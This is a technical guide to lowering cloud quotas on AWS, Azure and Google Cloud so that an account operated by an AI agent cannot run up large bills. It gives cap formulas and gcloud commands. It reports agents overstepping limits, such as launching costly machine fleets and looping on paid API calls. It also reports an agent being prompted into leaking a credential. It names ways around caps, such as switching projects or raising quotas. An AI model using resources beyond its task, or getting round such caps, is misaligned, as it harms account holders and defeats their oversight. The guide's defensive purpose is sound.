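# Setting cloud quotas below provider defaults for accounts operated by AI agents

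## What a cloud quota limits and why an account holder might lower it

A cloud quota is a limit that a cloud provider enforces on how much of one resource a customer's account can hold or use. Providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud rent out servers, storage and software services, which customers request through the provider's application programming interface (API). Software checks each request against a set of rules, including quotas. Most customers notice a quota only when they want it raised, but some providers also let customers set one below the value the provider would allow.

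Such a cap has a particular use in an agent-operated account, where an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out its own steps towards a goal) holds credentials to create or change resources. The agent can order servers as easily as an engineer can. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reported a case from May 2026 in which an agent launched five AWS machines, each with 48 virtual processors (vCPUs), to scan DN42, a hobbyists' computer network. The bill reached $6,531.30 in 24 hours, and AWS later cut it to $1,894. According to Cross, a rented server at $5 to $10 a month could have done the work.

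### The three checks on a request for a machine

Suppose an agent asks for a virtual machine, a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. The provider's identity and access management (IAM) system first checks whether the agent's identity may create machines. The provider then checks the quota by adding the new machine to what the account already has and comparing the total with the limit. If the request passes both checks, the provider looks for a free server in the data centre to put the machine on.

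When AWS refuses to launch a virtual machine on EC2, its service for renting them, the error code depends on the reason. *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* says that UnauthorizedOperation means the caller lacks permission, and InstanceLimitExceeded means the account has reached its limit on running machines. The message for a quota refusal is "Your quota allows for 0 more running instance(s)." A third code, InsufficientInstanceCapacity, means that AWS doesn't have enough hardware available. AWS lists all three in its advice on failed launches.

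Google has published more about the order of the first two checks. Google Cloud's *Method* page for `services.check` describes an admission test that a service must run before it carries out an operation, and which can return PERMISSION_DENIED. The quota check follows, as described on the *Method* page for `services.allocateQuota`. In the normal mode, a request for more than the remaining quota fails and uses none of it. If a request draws on several quotas and one falls short, the whole request fails. Both pages describe a framework for Google's services in general, so Compute Engine, Google's virtual-machine service, may differ in detail.

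On every provider, available hardware is a separate limit from quota. "Azure checks quota and capacity separately," according to Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas*, and a deployment can fail for lack of servers even when plenty of quota remains. *Azure capacity planning* (rmmartins, 2025) lists QuotaExceeded and OperationNotAllowed as quota errors, and SkuNotAvailable and AllocationFailed as hardware errors. Anyone testing a self-imposed cap needs to check which kind of error they got, because a launch that fails for lack of hardware doesn't show that the cap works.

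### Default quota, effective limit, and the kinds of quota

The default quota is the value that the provider gives an account before anyone changes it. In Google Cloud's example, the default is 200 firewall rules, which the company might later raise to 300 for everyone. The effective limit is the value that the provider enforces after all changes. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page on quota limits defines the two as equal unless there is an override, Google's name for a changed quota value. If a customer with the default of 200 firewall rules sets an override of 20, the effective limit is 20, and any attempt to create a twenty-first rule fails.

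AWS uses the term "applied quota" for much the same thing, but *What is Service Quotas?* defines it as the updated value after an increase. It also defines an adjustable quota as one that the customer can have increased. Google Cloud's *Quota and system limit terminology* defines a quota adjustment as a request to increase or decrease a value. These definitions reflect a practical difference, since AWS and Azure make it hard to lower a quota.

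An allocation quota limits how much of a resource can exist at one time. Google Cloud gives the example of a project with a quota of 100 virtual machines of a certain type. If 99 already exist, a request for ten more fails, though a request for one would succeed. The customer can make room by deleting machines, but not by waiting.

A rate quota limits use per period, such as API requests per minute, so a project that reaches it only has to wait for the next period. Once a project has used up its allowance for the minute, Compute Engine answers further requests with the error rateLimitExceeded. In the example from Google Cloud's *Compute Engine rate quotas and system limits*, a project that reaches its limit at 10:00:15 can send requests again at 10:01:00. AWS similarly throttles EC2 requests for each account in each region, according to its *Troubleshooting API request errors*. Google also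 has concurrent quotas, which limit how many long operations can run at the same time, but most of what an agent can overspend on falls under the other two kinds.

### What the provider counts

Each quota has a scope as well as a number, and Google includes the scope in the unit. The processor quota has the unit `1/{project}/{region}`, which means that processors are counted separately for each project (Google's basic subdivision of a customer's account) in each region (a geographical group of data centres). Google Cloud's *Quota* configuration example includes a limit on API calls with the unit `1/min/{project}`, which applies per minute to each project.

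Processor quotas apply separately in each region, so lowering the quota in only one region leaves an agent free to launch machines in the others. Some new Google accounts also have a quota on their total across all regions. In Google Cloud's example, a project with 48 vCPUs left in one region but 32 left overall can launch only 32.

Providers also count by machine family, a line of machine types with similar hardware. On Google Cloud, the E2 and N1 families share one pool of processor quota, and most other families have their own. Azure limits both the total vCPUs in each region and the vCPUs in each family, and a new machine must fit under both limits. In Microsoft's sample output, the regional total is 100 vCPUs and every listed family also has 100, so a customer who spreads machines over several families reaches the regional total first. The same sample allows 10,000 virtual machines,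 which the customer could never reach because each machine needs at least one vCPU. Google automatically sets its machine-count quota at ten times the processor quota. For a self-imposed cap, the processor quota matters more than the machine count.

Lowering processor quotas does not limit every type of machine. For several families built around graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, Google Cloud checks only the GPU quota. Cutting processor quotas therefore does not restrict those machines, though GPU quotas often start at zero. Providers also count stopped machines differently. Google Cloud's processor quota covers running machines and reservations, so stopping a machine frees quota. On Azure, a machine that has stopped and given up its hardware still counts until the customer deletes it.

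None of these units is money. AWS charges for the resources a customer launches or uses, not for a higher quota, and Microsoft describes Azure the same way. An allocation quota limits how fast an account can spend, but not the total. If the most expensive vCPU the quota allows costs *p* dollars an hour, a cap of *N* vCPUs limits processor charges to *N* × *p* dollars an hour, so the processor bill can reach *N* × *p* × *t* dollars after *t* hours. Storage and network traffic cost extra.

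The same arithmetic works for rate quotas. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from the security firm Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour. The charges came to about $50,000, or roughly $3.30 a call. If that API had an adjustable quota, a limit of 100 calls an hour would have kept the loss to about $330 for each hour the loop ran. It would also have limited legitimate work to 100 calls an hour, which might not have been enough.

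### Why defaults are higher than an agent needs

Providers set quotas largely to protect themselves and their other customers. Google Cloud says its quotas are meant to ensure fairness and prevent sudden spikes that would overload a service. AWS also cites a benefit to the account holder, which is to "prevent accidental provisioning of more resources than needed", and Microsoft lists mistaken consumption, badly sized deployments and deceptive use. Quotas are therefore partly designed to protect against accidents, but the provider picks the default without knowing what an account is for. A limit low enough to protect a hobbyist would get in the way of a retailer on a busy day.

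Quotas also tend to rise over time. Google Cloud raises most of a project's quotas when the customer turns on billing and may raise them again as use grows, and AWS increases some automatically. AWS may give a new or little-used account less than the published default, but an established account can have a very large quota. The documentation for AWS's command-line tool shows a sample account with a quota of 1,920 vCPUs for standard machines. The five machines in the DN42 case had 240 vCPUs in total, so the sample account could run eight such fleets at once without exceeding its quota.

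### The case for a lower value

An account holder might lower a quota because the provider enforces it, whereas an instruction such as "use one small server" depends on the agent to follow it. The agent may misjudge the instruction or lose track of it in a long task, or other text may lead it to do something else. The provider checks the agent's request against the quota regardless of why the agent sent it. With a cap of 8 vCPUs, AWS would have refused the first of the 48-vCPU machines in the DN42 case, whatever the agent had concluded about the size of the job. The cap would not have affected any other charges on the bill.

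The same holds when someone deceives the agent. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes how an attacker reached an exposed application at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and prompted an agent there to reveal the key to its model provider. Over three weeks the attacker used $600,000 worth of credits, which METR had received free. At the time, METR had no way to set a spending limit on its keys. Such a limit would have applied to the attacker as much as to METR. It would have had to come from the model provider, so a cloud quota would not have helped here, but an account holder might want a cloud quota for the same reason.

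The cap holds only if the agent cannot use its credentials to raise it. Enforcement is also imperfect. Google instructs services in its general framework to let requests through when the quota system returns certain server errors, and its interface marks each limit as precise or imprecise. A cap of 10 will therefore almost always limit usage to about 10, which is good enough when the alternative is several hundred.

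Cloud customers had reasons to lower their quotas before AI agents operated accounts. On 8 August 2018 a Google Cloud customer, apekshit... (2018), in *Resource quota limit decrease on a GCP project*, asked whether a project's limit could be lowered from 2,500 CPUs to 10 "to restrict any unauthorized resource usage". Google's support staff replied two days later that the customer could request a decrease on the same console page as an increase, by filling in a form for a team to validate. The worry at that time was human intruders, who might use a victim's account to mine cryptocurrency. Smith and Peacock (2023), in *New Cryptomining Protection Program offers $1 million for costly cryptomining attacks*, estimated that one such attack could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars within days. An AI agent could also start unwanted machines, using credentials that the account holder gave it on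 purpose.

### Why budget alerts and permissions do not do the same job

Many account holders rely on a budget alert, a message that the provider sends when spending passes a chosen amount. The alert does not stop the spending, and it arrives late. When shivaram asked for real-time warnings in *How to trigger GCP budget alerts on daily basis*, the reply quoted Google's documentation on the delay between incurring costs and receiving notifications. Costs usually appear in Google's billing reports within a day, but Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that they sometimes take longer. Multiplayer.it's *Google Cloud*, an Italian news report, describes the case of Jesse Davies, the founder of Agentic Labs, who had a budget of 10 Australian dollars on his account. An attacker found an old public service of his and sent it more than 60,000 requests, which used up the budget within minutes,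 and by morning he owed A$25,672.86.

Google has since added a control that does stop spending. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced spend caps as a public preview on 28 July 2026. When a service's estimated cost in one project exceeds a set monthly amount, Google pauses new use of that service. Nambi promises that the caps for AI services trigger within minutes, but Google's instructions recommend setting the cap a little below the true maximum because the customer still pays for any overrun. The preview covers four services, including the Gemini API and Cloud Run, but not Compute Engine, so a quota is still the control that blocks virtual machine purchases on Google Cloud in advance.

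Like a quota, a permission applies before an action happens, but it only determines whether an identity may perform that kind of action, not how many times. An agent's permission to create machines covers the five-hundredth machine as well as the first. Removing the permission works only if the agent never needs to create a machine. A quota lets the account holder allow a few machines and no more.

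A quota applies regardless of who launches a resource. Google Cloud shares a project's quotas across every application in it, so a machine that a colleague launches counts against the same quota as one the agent launches, and a cap low enough for the agent would also limit the colleague.

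## Giving the agent its own account and choosing the values

The account holder first gives the agent an account that nobody else uses, so that the cap doesn't limit colleagues, and then works out the values.

### Why the agent needs a separate account

Compute quotas apply to a whole project on Google Cloud, a whole account on AWS and a whole subscription on Azure. On Google Cloud, an override can apply to a single region or zone but, according to the quota API reference, not to a single user. The simpler approach of capping only the agent's identity is therefore unavailable there.

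BigQuery, Google's service for querying large datasets, comes closest to an exception. Google Cloud's *Create custom query quotas* describes two daily limits on the data that queries process, one for the whole project and one for each user. The per-user limit has the same value for every person and service account (an identity that software uses), and Google Cloud's *Controlling your BigQuery costs* confirms that a customer can't change it for just one of them. A feature request on Google's issue tracker describes a customer whose users could each query about 30 TB a day. Lowering the limit for everyone risked disrupting the automation account that updates the customer's tables.

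The per-user limit doesn't fully protect colleagues. In Google's example, ten users, one of them a service account, share a project limit of 50 TB a day and each have a personal limit of 10 TB. After they have used 40 TB between them, the service account uses another 6 TB and reaches its personal limit. A colleague then uses the last 4 TB, and BigQuery stops for all ten.

Separate projects avoid this because, as Google Cloud notes for its AI platform, use in one project doesn't reduce the quota available in another. AWS's *Best practices for a multi-account environment* lists separate quotas and API rate limits among the benefits of using several accounts. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) recommends a dedicated account for each agent workload, so that a rule against large machines affects nothing else. One account for all the agents would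 be easier to set up, but its cap would have to cover their combined peak, and one agent stuck in a loop could use up the others' share. A separate project also lets the account holder set Google Cloud's spend caps for the agent alone.

Isolating the agent in its own project works only if its credentials don't let it use another project's quota. Google tells BigQuery users who have reached a custom quota that they can run the query from another project with access to the same data. An agent with credentials in a second project could do the same, and an agent with permission to create projects could make a new one with fresh default quotas. The data can stay where it is, because an agent can read a shared dataset while its queries count against its own project. The agent also shouldn't have the Google Cloud Owner or Editor role in its own project, because both roles include permission to change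 quotas.

### Listing services and measuring use

The account holder next lists the services that the task needs. An agent that tests software might need virtual machines, disks and file storage, but not a data warehouse or AI models. On Google Cloud, the account holder can disable the APIs of services not on the list, and a disabled service doesn't need a cap as long as the agent can't re-enable it. AWS customers can get a similar result with a service control policy, a rule that is set above the account and blocks chosen kinds of requests.

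An unneeded service can lead to a large bill. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and had experimented with a chatbot on Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. Attackers extracted the agency's access keys from one of its machines and ran up $14,000 in charges for Claude models in a day. The chatbot was designed to use Haiku, a small Claude model, at an expected cost of under $100. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the setting that controlled access to individual models, which left all of them on by default.

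For each service that remains, the account holder needs to know the agent's peak concurrent use, the most it has held at any one moment. Google Cloud provides a usage chart for each quota, which covers seven days by default, so an agent with a heavy month-end job needs a longer period. The "current usage" column can miss the peak because it shows only the latest value for an allocation quota and the average over the past ten minutes for a per-minute quota. An agent that sends 600 requests in one minute and none in the other nine appears to send 60 a minute, and a cap based on that number would block most of the burst.

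A new agent has no usage history to base a quota on. The account holder can run the task once under supervision to measure its usage, or set a low cap and raise it after the first refused request. Google recommends the second approach for BigQuery, starting with a few gigabytes a day.

Each quota needs its own measurement, because an agent that runs 8 vCPUs on E2 machines and 4 on N2 machines draws on two separate quotas. Preemptible machines, which Google discounts but may shut down at short notice, normally count against the standard processor quota. Once a project has requested a separate preemptible quota, Google Cloud counts them only against that one, so an agent's project is simpler to cap if nobody makes that request. Some disks also count double. For example, 100 GB of the high-availability version of Google's Hyperdisk Balanced disk uses 200 GB of quota.

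### Calculating the cap

Peak use is too low a cap for most agents, because replacing a machine often means running the old one and the new one at the same time. The agent may also need room to recover from a failed attempt. The account holder can allow for both with a simple formula:

**Cap = peak use × replacement factor + spare**

The replacement factor is the number of machines that exist during an update divided by the usual number. On Google Cloud, it depends largely on the `maxSurge` setting for managed instance groups (sets of machines that Google creates and maintains from a template). Google Cloud's *Automatically apply VM configuration updates in a MIG* defines `maxSurge` as the number of new machines that the group may create above its target size during an update. If a group has *n* machines of equal size and may add *s* more, the factor is (*n* + *s*) / *n*.

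Suppose an agent runs a group of three machines with 4 vCPUs each, or 12 vCPUs in total. If the group is spread over three zones (separate locations within a region), Google's default lets it add three machines during an update, which brings it to 24 vCPUs, a factor of 2. A group in a single zone can add only one machine by default, which gives 16 vCPUs and a factor of 1.33. The account holder can also choose the RECREATE method, which requires a `maxSurge` of 0 and shuts down each machine before creating its replacement. The factor is then 1, but part of the service is unavailable during the update. Azure offers a similar choice. Microsoft's *Rolling upgrades with MaxSurge on Virtual Machine Scale Sets* explains that upgrading machines in place uses no extra quota but may reduce capacity during the upgrade.

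Doubling the peak is therefore a reasonable rule for small groups, but it sets the quota far too high for large ones. In another of Google's examples, a group of 1,000 machines with a surge of 10 per cent needs room for only 100 more, or 1.1 times its normal size. An agent that manages its machines without such a group may build a complete second copy before deleting the first, which again requires room for twice as many machines.

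If the cap leaves too little room, Google can't create all the extra machines. Under the default settings, the update can still take some old machines offline first, so it may just run more slowly. But if the account holder has set the group to keep every machine available, Google removes an old machine only after its replacement is running, so the update can't proceed if the cap leaves no room for an extra machine.

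The spare capacity covers retries. A request to create a machine might succeed without the reply reaching the agent, which then asks again and ends up with two machines. Room for one extra machine is usually enough for this kind of error. The agent in the DN42 case made a much larger error when, according to InfoQ, it repeatedly reapplied the template for its whole set of resources and duplicated the set. A cap with room for one failed attempt would have blocked the later copies. How much more spare capacity to allow depends on how much a refusal would disrupt the work.

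For the agent with three machines across three zones, multiplying the peak of 12 vCPUs by a factor of 2 gives a cap of 24. Adding room for one leftover machine would raise the cap to 28, but the example below uses 24.

### Setting everything else to zero

Each region has its own processor quota, so the account holder should also set the quota to zero in each unused region and, in the region the agent uses, for each unused machine family. Google accepts zero or any positive whole number. It also accepts -1, which means unlimited, so a script that uses -1 to mean "none" would remove the limit.

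Google lists more than 20 processor pools for its machine families, and each has a limit in every region, so most people will want to set the values with commands rather than in the console. If the project has a quota on total vCPUs, called "CPUs (All Regions)", the account holder should set it to 24 as well. That limit would cover any region that the account holder had overlooked or that Google opened later.

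Some of the values are already zero, though the console may not show them. In the thread *Automatically-generated 0-value compute quotas*, a developer, jwrackware, reported finding no quota listed for N4 machines in the region us-west4. When he tried to create one, Google refused because the limit was 0, and the quota then appeared in the list. Someone replied that the limit had probably been zero all along and that the console had a display bug. The account holder therefore can't tell from a missing entry whether the agent can launch that kind of machine, so it is safer to set the zero explicitly.

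GPU quotas often start at zero, and the account holder should leave them there unless the task needs a GPU. A zero quota protects the account without any setup, though it can be hard to raise. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a customer who wanted a single GPU to train a speech model found that the console accepted only a value "between 0 and 0", and Google automatically rejected a request made from the command line. The project-wide quota covers GPUs of all types in all regions, so the account holder should check it first, then check the separate quotas for preemptible GPUs and for TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

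### Estimating how much the agent could still spend

Once the caps are in place, the account holder can estimate the largest bill they still allow. That amount is the exposure:

**Exposure = sum over regions and resources of (cap × hourly price × hours until someone notices)**

The formula assumes the worst case, in which the agent reaches every cap immediately and stays there until someone stops it. As in the earlier arithmetic, it uses the price of the most expensive type the cap allows and excludes charges for usage that no quota covers.

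The hours are the hardest part to estimate. AWS billing data can be up to 24 hours old, according to InfoQ, and the operator in the DN42 case learned of the cost a day later, when AWS charged the card. Google's billing reports have a similar delay. Someone then has to read the report and act on it. An agent that goes wrong on a Friday evening may run all weekend. An estimate of 48 hours allows one day for the data to appear and another for someone to read it and respond.

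Under the cap of 24 vCPUs in one region and zero everywhere else, the agent could spend at most $57.60 on vCPUs over 48 hours (24 × $0.05 × 48), at an illustrative price of $0.05 per vCPU-hour. Its normal 12 vCPUs would account for $28.80 of that, so it could waste at most the other $28.80. If the account instead allowed 100 vCPUs in each of ten regions, the agent could spend up to $2,400.

| vCPUs allowed | Exposure over 1 hour | Exposure over 48 hours |
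|---|---|---|
| 24 in one region | $1.20 | $57.60 |
| 100 in one region | $5 | $240 |
| 100 in each of ten regions | $50 | $2,400 |

In this example, closing the nine unused regions cuts the exposure by a factor of ten, while lowering the remaining cap from 100 to 24 cuts it by a factor of about four. An account holder who is unsure of the agent's peak can therefore close the other regions first and set a generous cap in the one that remains. The $2,400 also assumes that only one machine family is open. With five equally priced families, each capped at 100 vCPUs in all ten regions, the exposure would be $12,000.

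Noticing sooner helps just as much. CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, records a request to launch a machine within minutes, and InfoQ advises teams to set alerts on those records before issuing the agent's first credential. If someone responded within an hour, the exposure in the example would fall from $57.60 to $1.20. Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes* for July 2026 announce early warnings of unusual spending based on near real-time estimates, but these cover only AI services, so they don't shorten the wait for virtual machines.

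### Which quotas limit cost well

A quota limits cost well when it counts roughly what the provider charges for. Processor quotas do this fairly well because a machine's price rises with its number of vCPUs, although high-memory machines cost more per vCPU.

Each GPU that a quota allows can add more to the bill than each vCPU. The customer who wanted one GPU expected to pay about $35 to $140 a month for 50 to 100 hours, or up to $1.40 an hour. At that price, one GPU left running for 48 hours would cost about $67, more than all 24 vCPUs in the example. The GPUs that companies use to train large models cost considerably more. Google sets separate quotas for different models of GPU, so an account holder can allow one cheap GPU and no expensive ones.

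Disk quotas are set in gigabytes, and providers charge for most disk space by the gigabyte. Disks cost little per hour, but they often outlast the machines that used them, and the charges continue until someone deletes them. At an illustrative $0.10 per gigabyte a month, 500 GB costs just over $3 for 48 hours. A forgotten 50,000 GB would cost $5,000 every month. For disks, the "hours until someone notices" may add up to months, so a tight cap is worthwhile despite the low price.

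BigQuery's daily limit is one of the best cost controls among Google's quotas. Under on-demand pricing, Google charges for the data each query processes, and the limit counts the same data. Google refuses an oversized query before it runs, so a project with a quota of 10 TB can't start a query over 11 TB. The default is 200 tebibytes (TiB, about 1.1 TB each) per project per day. At an illustrative $6 per TiB, that allows $1,200 of queries a day, while a cap of 1 TiB allows $6. The limit doesn't apply to customers on other pricing plans.

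With a daily quota, the customer calculates exposure by counting days rather than hours. Google resets the limit at midnight Pacific Time, so a problem that starts one evening and lasts 48 hours can use three days' allowance. The exposure would be $18 with the 1 TiB cap and $3,600 with the default.

Quotas on request rates are much less useful when the requests are cheap. An agent may check every few seconds whether a machine is ready, and a tight limit on those checks would slow it down without saving money. But a single request can create a machine with dozens of vCPUs. Compute Engine's limits on concurrent operations have the same weakness, since they can delay the creation of machines but don't limit how many the agent ends up with.

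Rate quotas limit spending on services that charge for each request, such as AI models, but the default may be far too high. Google Cloud gives the example of a project that can send 30,000 requests a minute to its AI platform in one region. If each request cost $0.001, that project could spend $1,800 an hour, or $86,400 over 48 hours. A cap of 100 requests a minute would reduce the 48-hour maximum to $288.

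That number is only as reliable as the price per request. A long prompt to a large model may cost hundreds of times as much as a short prompt to a small one, yet both count as one request. Most AI providers charge by the token, a small piece of text, so a token quota, where available, tracks spending more closely. On the Google services that support spend caps, the account holder can use a rate quota to slow a runaway agent and a spend cap to stop it.

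## Lowering quotas on Google Cloud

A Google Cloud customer can lower a quota in the web console, through the Cloud Quotas API, or through the older Service Usage API. The console is easiest for changing a few values. An agent's project may need dozens of caps, and the Cloud Quotas API is better for that because a script can set them all and be reused for the next project. The Service Usage API can do much the same, but Google Cloud lists its override methods only under the beta version, v1beta1. Most people who still use it do so through Terraform, which creates cloud resources from a written description.

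| Route | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Console, "Quota changes" dialog | Current |
| Cloud Quotas API and the `gcloud quotas` commands | Current |
| Service Usage API, consumer overrides | Beta |
| Terraform's `google_service_usage_consumer_quota_override` | Beta |
| `gcloud alpha services quota` commands | Alpha |

Older guides put "alpha" or "beta" before the `quotas` commands in `gcloud`, Google's command-line tool. But Google Cloud's *gcloud quotas preferences create*, updated in August 2026, gives the command without either word. The older override command is still alpha, and Google Cloud's *gcloud alpha services quota update* warns that the command might change without notice and that a permission error can mean the interface is open only to invited customers.

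Some services don't accept overrides. Google Cloud refers customers to each service's documentation to find out which. If a service doesn't accept a lower value, the account holder can disable its API or, for the few services that support spend caps, set one.

### Using the console

The person who sets the cap needs the Quota Administrator role on the project. In the console, they open "IAM & Admin", then "Quotas & System Limits", tick the quota and click Edit. They enter the lower number under "New value", click Done and submit the request. Any value below the default creates an override.

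Entering a number equal to or above the default in the same dialog can remove a cap, and the console may show a checkbox warning that the request will remove any overrides. To remove a cap on purpose, the account holder filters the list by "Has override: True", clicks Override next to the quota and chooses "Reset value". The filter also shows every cap in the project, which makes it easy to notice a missing one.

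### Google's example of halving a TPU quota

The Cloud Quotas API uses two kinds of record. A QuotaInfo is read-only and describes one quota, including its ID, its current value and the regions where that value applies. A QuotaPreference holds the customer's desired value in its `preferredValue` field. Google Cloud's *Cloud Quotas API overview* describes the system as declarative, meaning the customer states the desired value and Google tries to bring the quota to it. If the customer changes the preference, Google uses the latest version.

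Google Cloud's *Implement common use cases* works through a decrease for TPUs from 20 to 10 in each region:

1. The customer lists the project's Compute Engine quotas and finds the one with the ID `V2-TPUS-per-project-region`. Its value is 20 in each of four regions.
2. The customer creates a QuotaPreference for that ID with a `preferredValue` of 10. The request names no region, so it applies to all four.
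3. The customer reads the QuotaInfo again and finds a value of 10 in every region.

The change lowers the number of these TPUs the project can hold across the four regions from 80 to 40. Google's request also includes a justification and a contact email address, though the address is optional for a decrease.

Anyone who copies the example may get an error, because the example halves the quota without waiving Google's safety check against cuts of more than 10 per cent.

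### The two safety checks

Google Cloud's *Cloud Quotas V1 API* defines two checks that Google runs before it lowers a quota. One blocks any change that would put the effective limit below current use, and the other blocks any change that would cut the effective limit by more than 10 per cent. These checks make sense for a company whose customers depend on the project, since a mistyped number could otherwise stop the company from adding machines when traffic rises.

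For an agent's project, the 10 per cent check is mostly an obstacle. Unless the check is waived, lowering a quota from 200 vCPUs to 24 would take 22 requests. Small cuts could never reach zero, because quotas are whole numbers and even a cut from 9 to 8 is 11 per cent.

Each check has its own `gcloud` flag to waive it, and both checks stay on unless the customer adds the flag:

- `--allow-high-percentage-quota-decrease` permits a cut of more than 10 per cent.
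- `--allow-quota-decrease-below-usage` permits a limit below current use.

The Service Usage API has a `force` setting that skips every safety check and a `forceOnly` setting that skips only the checks the customer specifies. According to Google Cloud, a request can't use both.

The account holder should normally waive only the percentage check. If Google then refuses a cap because current usage exceeds it, the project may contain machines the account holder had forgotten, and it is better to find them before the agent starts work.

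### Setting the 24-vCPU cap

In one of Google's sample projects, the processor quota is 200 in the region us-central1 and 100 in each of three other regions. Suppose the account holder wants to give an agent the cap of 24 vCPUs from the earlier example in us-central1, and nothing anywhere else. If the project has no earlier preferences for this quota, two commands are enough:

```
gcloud quotas preferences create \
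  --project=agent-project \
  --service=compute.googleapis.com \
  --quota-id=CPUS-per-project-region \
  --dimensions=region=us-central1 \
  --preferred-value=24 \
  --preference-id=agent-cpus-us-central1 \
  --allow-high-percentage-quota-decrease

gcloud quotas preferences create \
  --project=agent-project \
  --service=compute.googleapis.com \
  --quota-id=CPUS-per-project-region \
  --preferred-value=0 \
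  --preference-id=agent-cpus-other-regions \
  --allow-high-percentage-quota-decrease
```

The second command names no region, so Google Cloud applies it to every region that has no preference of its own. It sets the quota to zero in the other three regions and leaves it at 24 in us-central1. The account holder should run the commands in this order, because if the zero were set first, us-central1 could have no quota until the command that sets 24 ran.

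That exception can also leave quota available in a region by accident. If someone once asked for 300 vCPUs in us-west1, that region already has its own preference, and setting the general quota to zero doesn't change it. The account holder should run `gcloud quotas preferences list` first and lower any regional preferences one by one. Changing an existing preference requires `update` instead of `create`, because Google keeps only one preference for each combination of quota and region.

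The account holder also has to repeat the second command, with the right quota ID, for each unneeded machine family that has its own processor quota. The command `gcloud quotas info list` lists the IDs, according to Google Cloud's *Manage quotas using the gcloud CLI*. The guide also warns that a command may fail with a permission error if the account holder hasn't used the `--billing-project` flag to specify which project's Cloud Quotas API request allowance to use.

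In another of Google's samples, the processor quota is only 20 in each region. Raising it to 24 would need Google's approval, so the account holder would have to apply for the increase or stay at 20.

An organisation with several agents could set the caps once in a template project and copy them to each new agent's project. Google Cloud publishes a short program that reads every QuotaPreference in one project and creates the same set in another. The program doesn't waive the safety checks, so the account holder would have to add a waiver before using it for large decreases.

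### Reading the result

The command `gcloud quotas preferences describe` shows whether Google has applied a preference. The output includes the `preferredValue` that the customer asked for and the `grantedValue` that Google has approved so far. The `reconciling` field is true while Google is still working on the request. Once it is false or missing, the granted value is final.

In one of Google's examples, a customer has asked for 100 vCPUs and the `grantedValue` is 50. Because `reconciling` is true, that number may still change. For the agent's cap, the account holder wants the preferred and granted values to both be 24. If the granted value is still 200, the cap isn't in force. If Google refuses a request or grants only part of it, the `stateDetail` field gives the reason.

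The QuotaInfo for the same quota provides a second check. Its `quotaValue` field is the current value, and `resetValue` appears to be the value the quota would return to if the customer removed the cap. In Google Cloud's example, a limit on read requests has a `quotaValue` of 100 and a `resetValue` of 200. After the two commands above, the `quotaValue` in us-central1 should be 24, probably with a `resetValue` of 200.

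According to the API reference, Google also treats a quota request as a decrease if its preferred value is below `resetValue`. Raising a quota from 24 to 150 would therefore count as a decrease if the reset value were above 150, and it might not need approval. This is one reason not to give the agent permission to change quotas.

Google's samples use inconsistent field names. In the TPU example, the current value is in a field called `quotaValue` before the change and `value` afterwards, so anyone writing a script to read these fields should check a real response first.

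### How fast a cap takes effect

According to Google Cloud's *gcloud quotas preferences*, quota decreases are "fulfilled immediately", while increases need approval. That is a change from 2018, when Google's support staff told a customer that a team would validate a request for a decrease. For BigQuery, however, Google Cloud promises only that a lower quota takes effect "within a few minutes". Google Cloud's *Managing Consumer Quota*, a guide for companies that run their own services on Google's quota system, says that a successful request starts an operation and that the change then has to reach the systems that enforce the quota, which may explain the delay.

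An agent can start many machines in a few minutes, so the account holder should set the caps, wait a few minutes for them to take effect, and test them before giving the agent its credentials. With a cap of 24 vCPUs, a request for one E2 machine with 32 vCPUs should fail with a quota error. The test costs nothing if the cap works. If the machine starts, the account holder can delete it and look for the mistake.

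### What happens to machines that are already running

An account holder may need to cap a project in which the agent already has machines. Suppose the agent is running 12 vCPUs and the account holder sets the cap to 8, waiving the check on current use. Google's definition of that check doesn't cover what happens next. But Google compares use with the quota when someone requests a resource, which suggests that the existing machines would keep running and that Google would refuse new ones until use had fallen far enough to make room.

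If a lower quota only blocks new machines, existing ones will keep running and adding charges. In an emergency, the account holder can set the quota to zero, but must still stop or delete the existing machines. Setting the quota first helps when an agent replaces machines as fast as someone deletes them, because the replacements should then fail.

A cap below current use could also keep a stopped machine from restarting, because a machine gives up its share of the quota when it stops and needs room under the cap to start again. If an agent had three 4-vCPU machines running under a cap of 8 vCPUs and stopped one for maintenance, it probably couldn't restart that machine, because the other two already fill the cap. An account holder who plans to rely on any of this behavior should test it first in a spare project with a couple of small machines.

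### How overrides combine

Google's quota system has three kinds of override, each set by a different party. A customer sets a consumer override on its own use. An administrator of the folder or organisation above the project sets an admin override. (An organisation is the top level of a company's Google Cloud resources, and folders group projects within it.) The owner of the service, which for Compute Engine is Google, sets a producer override, typically to grant an increase.

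Google Cloud records all three next to the default limit and the effective limit, without a formula for combining them. But Google Cloud does have a rule that a consumer override can't grant more than the admin override, the producer override or the default would allow. Together with the purpose of each kind, that suggests the following:

**Effective limit = the lowest of the consumer override, the admin override and the provider's value**

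The provider's value is the producer override if one is set, and otherwise the default. Unset overrides are left out of the calculation. The table applies the formula to a project with a default quota of 100 vCPUs in a region, which Google has agreed to increase to 200.

| Admin override | Consumer override | Effective limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 200 |
| None | 24 | 24 |
| 50 | None | 50 |
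| 50 | 24 | 24 |
| 50 | 80 | 50 |

If an admin override of 50 and a consumer override of 24 are both in place, removing the consumer override raises the limit only to 50. An admin override could therefore act as a second, higher cap.

In principle, customers can set an admin override, which Google Cloud describes as a way for the administrator of a parent folder or organisation to limit how much of a shared pool one project can use. A field records which folder or organisation the request came from. However, the method is still in beta, and each quota's `allowsAdminOverrides` setting determines whether it can be overridden this way. The account holder should check that setting for the processor quota, then set an admin override in a spare project and confirm that the effective limit falls.

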